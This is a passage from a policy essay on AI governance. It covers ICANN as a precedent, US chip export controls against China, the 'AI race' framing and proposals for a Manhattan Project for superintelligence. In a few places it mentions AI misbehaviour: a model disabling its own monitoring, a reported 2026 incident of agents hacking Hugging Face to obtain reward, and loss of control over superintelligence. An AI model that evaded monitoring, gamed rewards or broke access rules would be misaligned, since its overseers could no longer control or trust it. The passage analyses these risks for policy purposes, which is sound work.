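In March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to develop a plan for replacing the American role, and said it would reject any plan that gave the role to governments or an intergovernmental body. This condition ruled out what China and Russia had wanted. A month later Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference on the future of internet governance, where governments, businesses and civil society took turns speaking from separate microphones. Brazil had supported state sovereignty, but in Mueller's account its officials told the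 Americans that if they wanted a multistakeholder institution, they should be consistent and end their own role in it.

The plan took two years to write. It overhauled ICANN's bylaws to make the board more accountable, which removed the main objection to letting the corporation act alone. ICANN's board accepted the plan on 10 March 2016 and NTIA approved it on 9 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents said that President Barack Obama was handing the internet to Russia and China. The administration replied that an independent ICANN would better protect against those governments, because they could no longer cite American control to justify their own. Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas asked a federal court to stop the transfer. The court refused the day before the contract expired, as reported in Light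 Reading's *GOP Fails to Block Transfer of Net-Naming Operation*.

Nobody using the internet on 1 October would have noticed a difference. The same staff maintained the same lists, and ICANN remained a California corporation subject to American courts. ICANN's independence faced a harder test in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domain endings after the Russian invasion. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

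On 17 December 2025, twenty years after Tunis, governments agreed in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. They also made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body with its own secretariat, and repeated the ambiguous Tunis wording about respective roles. The assembly adopted the text by consensus, but many governments were "equally unhappy" with it, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, and the United States recorded reservations about a long list of paragraphs. The next review is due in 2035.

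### Why the network stayed whole

A country that set up its own root would cut itself off from everyone who stayed with the common one. In the earlier payoff tables, the reward for defecting alone would therefore be lower than in either game, perhaps 1 instead of the stag hunt's 3. With the other payoffs unchanged, a country does better by staying whenever it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to stay, compared with two thirds in the stag hunt. Nearly every network in the world already used the common root, so no government had much reason to doubt that the others would stay.

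For the same reason, American control was less dangerous to other countries than it sounded. Washington could in principle have removed a rival's ending from the list, but the rival and its friends could then have consulted other servers, and the United States would have lost the global network that its own companies depended on. China could also keep its sovereignty where it cared most, by running the .cn directory and blocking foreign sites at home, while staying on the common root.

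Cheating would also have been easy to detect. Anyone can send the same query to two root servers and compare the answers, so the parties did not need inspectors. By contrast, American surveillance programmes on the same network ran for years before Snowden revealed them, and governments have never agreed on common limits to spying. This is partly because such an agreement would be very hard to check, and partly because states gain more from spying than from breaking the root.

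As in the Baruch Plan, the United States was to give up its control last, and it kept that control for sixteen years past its own deadline. Other countries found the delay insulting, but unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, they risked little by waiting because they could use the internet safely in the meantime.

### How much the United States gave up

A less flattering explanation is that the US government gave up the right to approve changes to the list of domain endings because the right mattered little by comparison with its other sources of influence and had become a diplomatic liability. Washington's influence over the internet came mainly from American companies, which ran the most popular search engines, social networks and cloud services, and from American intelligence agencies, which could draw on the data that passed through those services.

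Later events support much of this. ICANN's bylaws prohibit it from regulating content, and no comparable institution deals with censorship, disinformation or the collection of personal data. Governments have moved further apart on those subjects. According to Mueller, the United States began treating the internet as a matter of national security in about 2018, starting with restrictions on Chinese apps and equipment that continued under both parties. By 2024 American regulators were claiming authority over how providers route traffic, and the European Union was writing security rules for parts of the naming system.

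The cynical reading explains why the United States could safely give up control. It does not explain why China and Russia stayed on the root while Washington controlled it, which is better explained by what they would have lost by leaving. The transfer was also politically difficult, and the administration spent two years defending it against people who believed that the contract protected free speech. Their fear that authoritarian governments would take over ICANN has not come true.

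### What carries over to AI

Verity Harding, DeepMind's former policy head, argues in *AI Needs You* (2024) that political leaders and ordinary participants shaped spaceflight, in vitro fertilization and the internet instead of leaving them to their inventors. American presidents competed in space but also sought cooperation, which led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Britain set limits on embryo research that scientists and the public could accept. In her account, ICANN grew out of patient work by "normal people in meeting rooms", and she hopes for a similarly independent body for AI.

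In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on Harding's book and two others, Chesterman (2025) accepts her call for wider participation but finds the examples curious. Private interests now drive spaceflight, and fertility treatment had an unusually clear goal, which made limits easier to draw. ICANN deals with a very narrow, easily defined set of disputes, and the internet's openness also helped companies build surveillance tools. The Morning Star's review of the book similarly objects that ICANN regulates internet addresses, not what people do with them.

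These objections are strongest against a general AI agency modelled on ICANN. They matter less for Harding's broader claim that politics can shape a technology. Her space example may be more relevant to rivals than her internet one, because the two superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit under the Outer Space Treaty, a limit that suited both, while they were still racing to the Moon.

Mueller values ICANN more than most people do, but he is also the most dismissive about copying it for AI. In his Internet Governance Project speech, he said that AI has "no centralized root zone", and so nothing that would give all the parties an interest in a common institution. ICANN also had the advantage that domain names were new, so only one national government had authority over them to defend. Even then, ICANN took about a dozen years to become stable.

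Some parts of AI resemble the address system. AI systems from different companies need common technical standards to exchange messages or carry out tasks for each other, and a company that invents its own loses access to everyone else's systems. Developers would similarly benefit from a common format for reporting incidents. If a laboratory in California and another in Beijing both found that a model had disabled its own monitoring, and described the event in the same categories, other developers could see that it had happened twice and look for a shared cause. Neither laboratory would have to reveal how to build the model. Engineers could agree on the format much as they agreed on internet standards, but the format would not make companies file reports, and outsiders might never learn of an incident that a company kept to itself. A duty to report would need law and some means of checking.

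The analogy fails for the most capable AI systems, because they may be more valuable to a state when a rival lacks them. American control of the root was useful only while other countries, including China, stayed connected, whereas the chip controls of November 2026 are meant to shut Chinese companies out. A government that broke a promise to limit training would not cut itself off from anything. It could gain a lead, and other countries might not find out until the model was finished.

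## The American programme to win the AI race

Over about nine years, under both parties, American officials came to treat AI as a contest with China. They restricted what China could buy, and from 2025 they also loosened the rules on American developers and promoted American AI abroad.

### How the race became policy

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan for AI with three targets: to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, to make major breakthroughs by 2025 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people in Washington read the last target as a bid for dominance. The plan partly supported that reading, because it called AI a new focus of international competition and encouraged civilian and military researchers to share their work. But most of it dealt with research, industry and public services, and it did not commit China to building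 superintelligence.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the following year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its fifteen members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which sold computing services to the government. The commission reported in March 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete in the age of AI. It asked Congress to double non-military funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and to work with Japan and the Netherlands to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. But it also recommended seeking a promise from China and Russia that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

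In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, went further than the commission. He said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Unlike a two-generation lead, that goal has no point at which a government can stop, so any Chinese progress is a reason for new controls.

The first broad controls on AI chips followed on 7 October. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these controls and the following year's rules were meant to stop China buying or making advanced chips critical for military advantage. The chatbot ChatGPT appeared several weeks after the first controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials then grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Many in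 Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Those beliefs made the chip controls, which had begun with a narrower military purpose, seem much more important.

### "Winning the Race"

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published "Winning the Race", also titled *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). In its introduction, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares the contest with the race to the Moon. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. However, on the day the plan was published, Trump signed three executive orders that turned some of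 these goals into instructions to government agencies.

On regulation, the plan directs agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI work are to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where the money goes. Earlier that month the Senate had removed a moratorium on such laws from a large budget bill, as Construction Dive reported, so the funding condition was another way to put pressure on the states. The White House also asked for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden. Alongside this deregulation, the plan supports research into how models work and how to control them, and calls for the government to test the most capable ones for national security risks.

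Data centres get the most practical help. Agencies are to exempt more of them from full environmental review, speed up their permits and offer federal land for the buildings and their power stations. The White House also wants to keep existing power plants open and connect new ones faster, because China has been expanding its electricity supply while American capacity has stagnated.

Abroad, the government will promote complete packages of American hardware, models and applications. Buyers may get loans and guarantees, and the packages must comply with export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). Under the plan, allies should also adopt the American controls, and those that sell China what the United States withholds could face tariffs or other measures. Promoting exports was a marked change from Biden's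 policy, which had relied heavily on restriction, as CNAS (2025) noted. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Officials have also used that goal to justify withholding chips.

The plan treats American AI as what economists call a club good, open to countries that accept American conditions. But the White House also encourages companies to publish model weights, which makes them available to China too.

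### How the chip controls work

Developers train large models on thousands of chips that work in parallel and constantly exchange results. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The US government can control chips made in Taiwan because it claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American software or machinery, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. Companies need a licence to sell China any chip above a set performance threshold, and BIS normally refused these licences. Separate rules cover the machines Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves.

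BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had slower links to other chips, and sold it legally in China.

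In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by replacing link speed with performance density, the score divided by the chip's area (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Without a density limit, a buyer could combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just under one of the new thresholds.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China under 2022 rule? | Under 2023 rule? |
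|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |

The H20 was weak for training, but its large amount of fast memory made it useful for running finished models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence after all. Three months later it reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the shipments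 Washington allowed as limited.

Someone who believes that computing power will decide a race for lasting dominance should not sell it to the rival for a share of the revenue. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Supporters of such sales often argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. This argument could be right, but it assumes a long commercial rivalry in which market share matters more than being first.

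### From owning chips to renting them

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Many of the customers were Chinese companies, above all ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

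Biden's officials answered in January 2025, days before leaving office, with a global rule. It exempted 18 close allies from most limits, capped the number of chips that about 120 other countries could import and kept the ban on China, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. It also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. Allies and chip companies objected, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. By that summer it had drafted limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, but the replacement did not come until November 2026.

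The new threshold for rented computing is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure. Leading American companies train on clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more, so the threshold would cover almost any serious attempt to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, and renting through an intermediary also counts. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review. Separately, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States that files monthly reports.

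BIS also maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about this claim, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting and the government had let the practice grow for three years.

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The Commerce Department had begun investigating in 2024, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that it had acted late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood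 both sides, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Concern about trade relations could therefore outweigh the aim of winning the race, even in the department that enforces the chip controls.

### Did the controls slow China?

The American lead in models shrank as chip controls tightened. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI index found the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Critics of the controls conclude that denying China chips cannot preserve a lead in models.

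These figures would be better evidence if China had gone without American chips. But Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports his claim alongside an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If DePue is right, the gap is narrow partly because Chinese developers got American chips despite the controls. They have also learned from American models' answers, which chip controls cannot prevent.

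There is better evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The Tech Portal reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres ahead of the November rule. They would hardly have done so if Chinese chips were as good and plentiful as foreign ones. A chip shortage also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, and comparing the two countries' best models does not measure either.

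It is harder to say whether the controls sped up China's chip industry, because the two main types have opposite effects. The ban on exporting advanced chips to China guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers, and Beijing strengthened that effect when it discouraged purchases of the H20. The ban on exporting advanced chipmaking machines makes it harder for them to meet the demand. In August 2023, Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose advanced processor came from a Chinese factory. Yet in June 2025 the official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

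China has been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2014, when it set up a national investment fund to do so, so not all of its progress since 2022 is a response to the controls. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, and investment followed. On present evidence, they have reduced China's access to computing power without giving the United States a secure lead in models. If Chinese factories eventually produce good chips in large numbers, the United States will lose the ability to restrict China's supply, and the controls may have made this happen sooner.

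The controls also show how difficult verification can be. Two years after the Megaspeed investigation began, the public still did not know where all of the company's chips had gone, even though chips are physical objects made by few manufacturers. The 2025 plan proposed chip features that would make it possible to verify a chip's location. Any future agreement to limit AI training would need similar tools that both Chinese and American inspectors trust.

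### Giving up safety rules to go faster

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether the sacrifice would bring security even if the race is real, and argues that it depends on three false promises.

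One promise of racing is that the faster country gets a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a government would be giving up permanent safeguards for a few months' advantage. Supporters of racing could answer that a short-lived lead needs constant renewal, which makes delay more damaging, but the same argument would justify removing safeguards indefinitely.

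Abiri also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation. He argues that companies know what they will be liable for when rules are clear, and that uncertainty about liability can delay them more than compliance does. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness, and this is weak evidence about AI. A duty to test a model for three months before release would delay a leading laboratory by three months, regardless of how environmental rules affected car makers.

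The third claim he disputes is that deregulation makes a country safer. He argues that it leaves propaganda and cyberattacks unchecked in the near term and later makes biological weapons easier to build. In the long term, he says, competitors will deploy AGI that they cannot control. This is the strongest part of his case because these dangers do not depend on which country is ahead.

If Abiri is right on all three points, neither of the earlier payoff tables applies. Each country would do better by keeping its safety rules whatever the other did, so neither would need a treaty to persuade it, though an agreement would still help with accidents that cross borders. He argues that governments choose otherwise because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians like simple stories.

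There is little evidence that China is deregulating too. It kept adding binding rules while the United States was removing them. Since August 2023 China has required companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security before release, and since September 2025 it has required them to label AI-generated content. Much of this regulation serves censorship, and it does little about systems that companies use only internally.

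### Self-policing in 2026

In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors and have a committee of each board read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

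CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

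Going by Abiri's argument, one would expect less oversight than this from a government committed to winning a race. Washington asked for it without waiting for Beijing to do the same. But the measures are modest. Some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to. Each will hire its own auditor, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after companies had disclosed hacking incidents involving their models.

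Talk of a race may also be more a justification for Trump's deregulation of AI than a cause of it. He favours deregulation in many industries where nobody mentions China, and McDermott Will & Emery list it among the existing aims that the 2025 plan mirrors. He is also willing to burden AI companies to hold China back. The November chip rule, which runs to 132 pages and which Nvidia lobbied against, requires American exporters to investigate their customers' customers. This legal duty is far stricter than anything the accord requires of a company that trains a dangerous model.

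### One race, several or none

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, disputes that AI development is a single race with one winner. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership, and that neither can achieve true dominance. He accepts that they compete, and in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre count at least five contests, including inventing new AI, using it in the economy and in national security, and shaping the technology that other countries adopt.

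A country can be ahead in inventing AI models and behind in spreading AI through its economy. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that China is probably ahead in the second. It cites more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's chatbot and more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's open models. Those figures measure popularity better than economic benefit, but they explain why the United States might protect its lead in inventing models by restricting chips and still lose customers abroad to cheaper Chinese models.

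Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to distinguish the AI race from the rhetoric about it in 2018, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of China racing towards superintelligence. He says that American advocates of a sprint have assumed that China shares their goal. The Chinese government's main AI programme, announced in August 2025, supports his argument, since it is about applying AI across industry and public services. Chinese companies fit his account less easily. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal in September 2025, and DeepSeek has long said that it wants to build AGI.

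China's restraint may also be partly involuntary. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both government policy and constraints on the industry. If Beijing emphasizes applications because it lacks the chips for a sprint, it might join the sprint once it has them. If it instead doubts that there is a decisive prize, a highly public American effort to win one could change its mind. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because China would behave much the same today in either case.

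*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), also disputes the premise of a lasting lead. It argues that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's output, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies sent its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

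Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. The most advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft have remained hard to copy for decades, because making them takes factories and experience that competitors cannot get from reading a paper. Supporters of chip controls can therefore accept that algorithms leak and still want to restrict chips, which are harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson also allow that an AI able to improve itself could keep extending its lead, but only if each improvement makes the next one easier. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. Nobody has shown that they are right, and the case for a decisive strategic advantage depends on whether they are.

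People who have worked on the policy see the American lead as small but worth protecting. In *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both served in Biden's White House, write that the lead "might seem unassailable", since American companies are ahead on almost every general assessment. They then set out what the country needs in order to win. Even a temporary lead can be useful. If an American laboratory has the first model that can find serious flaws in banking software, for example, it can help banks repair them before a foreign model can do the same. This argument is close to Bessent's about cyberattacks, and it does not depend on the race having an end.

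Arbel and Tokson agree that a lead is worth having. They object to putting it above everything else, as Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth did when he ordered the military to adopt AI faster. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. If the American lead is two to three months, as estimated, a laboratory that stopped for three months to repair a dangerous fault in its best model would use up all of it. Hegseth's reasoning suggests that the laboratory should keep going, whereas someone who fears loss of control would say that the repair is the best use of the lead.

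## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing to build superintelligence in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that the US government would take charge of the work, as it had with the atomic bomb, and argued that it should. He considered a lead of about two years the main hope for safety, because a laboratory that far ahead of its rivals could stop for three months to repair a dangerous fault and still finish first. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on keeping very capable AI under control, until the company fired him. He also had a financial interest in the subject, having launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

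### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner's forecast extends two trends. The computing power behind the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better methods were reducing the computing power needed for a given result by about the same factor. Together they amount to a roughly tenfold gain each year. He thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in methods within one year and reach superintelligence by 2030.

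Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war. An American-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of similar size with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and by his figures the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. He argues that if superintelligence produced a century's worth of military inventions in less than ten years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Nuclear weapons might not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could disable its launchers and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

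Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator with this power might never lose it. Earlier dictators depended on soldiers and police who could rebel, whereas machines could be perfectly obedient. He says he does not know what China's leaders intend, but given their record he would not take the risk. He also expects China to be a serious competitor. It can make usable AI chips, and in a decade it has added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. It could steal whatever else it needs from American laboratories, whose security he describes as very poor.

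Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated would have gained little. If a few months' lead on superintelligence meant dominance, a government that secretly resumed work might win before anyone could respond.

A large lead would also make the work safer. Aschenbrenner regards controlling systems much smarter than people as an unsolved problem, and he expects that developers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment. A country two years ahead could do that without losing its lead, but one only two months ahead would almost certainly keep going.

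In his view, companies could not keep out Chinese spies, and a chief executive should not command such a weapon. He expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies might remain privately owned and work as defence contractors do. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would receive civilian benefits and a promise of non-interference if it gave up any superintelligence project of its own.

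In November 2024, the idea gained official support from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations, and the commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

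The commission wanted long contracts for AI and data-centre companies but did not propose a budget. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reported that the commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, with the lead varying by technology. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. His point supports deploying AI quickly at least as much as inventing AGI first. A later commission report instead ranked a new federal body for economic statecraft first, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

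### What the winner would have to survive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Their argument does not require superintelligence to be near. They argue that, under these assumptions, a country could win only by getting through a possible war, keeping control of the system, and then preventing the system's owners from ending democracy at home.

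If China's leaders believed that an American system was about to disarm them, they would have the same reason to stop it that Aschenbrenner gives Americans for finishing first. They might attack data centres or chip factories and hope that Washington would not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see few ways to avoid this danger. If China did not understand what was at stake, the United States would have no rival to race. If Washington tried to hide the project, its buildings, power use and staff would reveal it. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not steal the technology would have more reason to attack the project.

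Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also count war among the main dangers, but they are less sure that anyone would start one deliberately. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over research that looked harmless. They describe several ways miscalculation could lead to war instead. Inspectors can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that hackers had already got into its weapons networks, or might have let machines decide when to launch to save time. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

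Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, but they argue that it must be higher if the case for racing holds. If AI improved slowly, rivals would keep up or intervene, and nobody would gain dominance. A decisive lead therefore requires very fast improvement, which would leave engineers little time to adapt their methods of control. Losing control would also do more damage, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could defeat its owner's too. The link between speed and danger is plausible, though it would matter less if control turned out to be easy. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will be, citing investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain a reward.

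Aschenbrenner partly shares the concern about the danger to democracy. He fears that the head of a private laboratory could stage a coup, which is one reason he wants the government in charge. He points out that the American armed forces could already seize power, but that laws, courts and the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders.

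But a machine that obeyed every order would remove the last of those protections in the United States, just as he says it would in a dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, and they doubt that anyone could work these out during a secret crash programme. The lack of such principles is a serious gap in Aschenbrenner's plan, although a joint or delayed project would also need to develop them.

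### The claim that states face a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to put humanity ahead of their own security. In their example, the United States can build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which the US government considers as bad as losing control. A rational government would then go ahead, despite the risk of human extinction. On the same figures, an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would make holding back the safer choice.

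They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, with A's first, are these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The numbers in the paper's table fit this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A's average payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races. Holding back is better for A whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work. Inspectors would only have to make cooperation fairly believable.

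That low threshold depends on two of the payoffs in the table. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only slightly less than the 1 it would get if both raced. Yet Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst outcome. If that outcome scores −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, A needs to be more than 86 per cent sure that B will hold back. They could reply that a race is almost as bad as defeat, since it may end in war or extinction, but a government that expected to win safely would disagree.

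The payoff for racing alone is only 2 because Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security rather than supremacy. With a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and ignoring war, a government that valued sole possession of superintelligence at more than about 11 would race even if it fully trusted its rival, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman show that two governments driven by fear could stop each other from racing, but not that fear is the only motive of the US and Chinese governments.

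Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive about what an agreement should cover. Limits on all military AI would probably fail, because civilian and military systems look alike and both would be in use everywhere. A superintelligence project would be easier to single out because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on it. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

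### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they oppose an American Manhattan Project, arguing that China would see it coming and respond. They also doubt that governments could enforce a general halt. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

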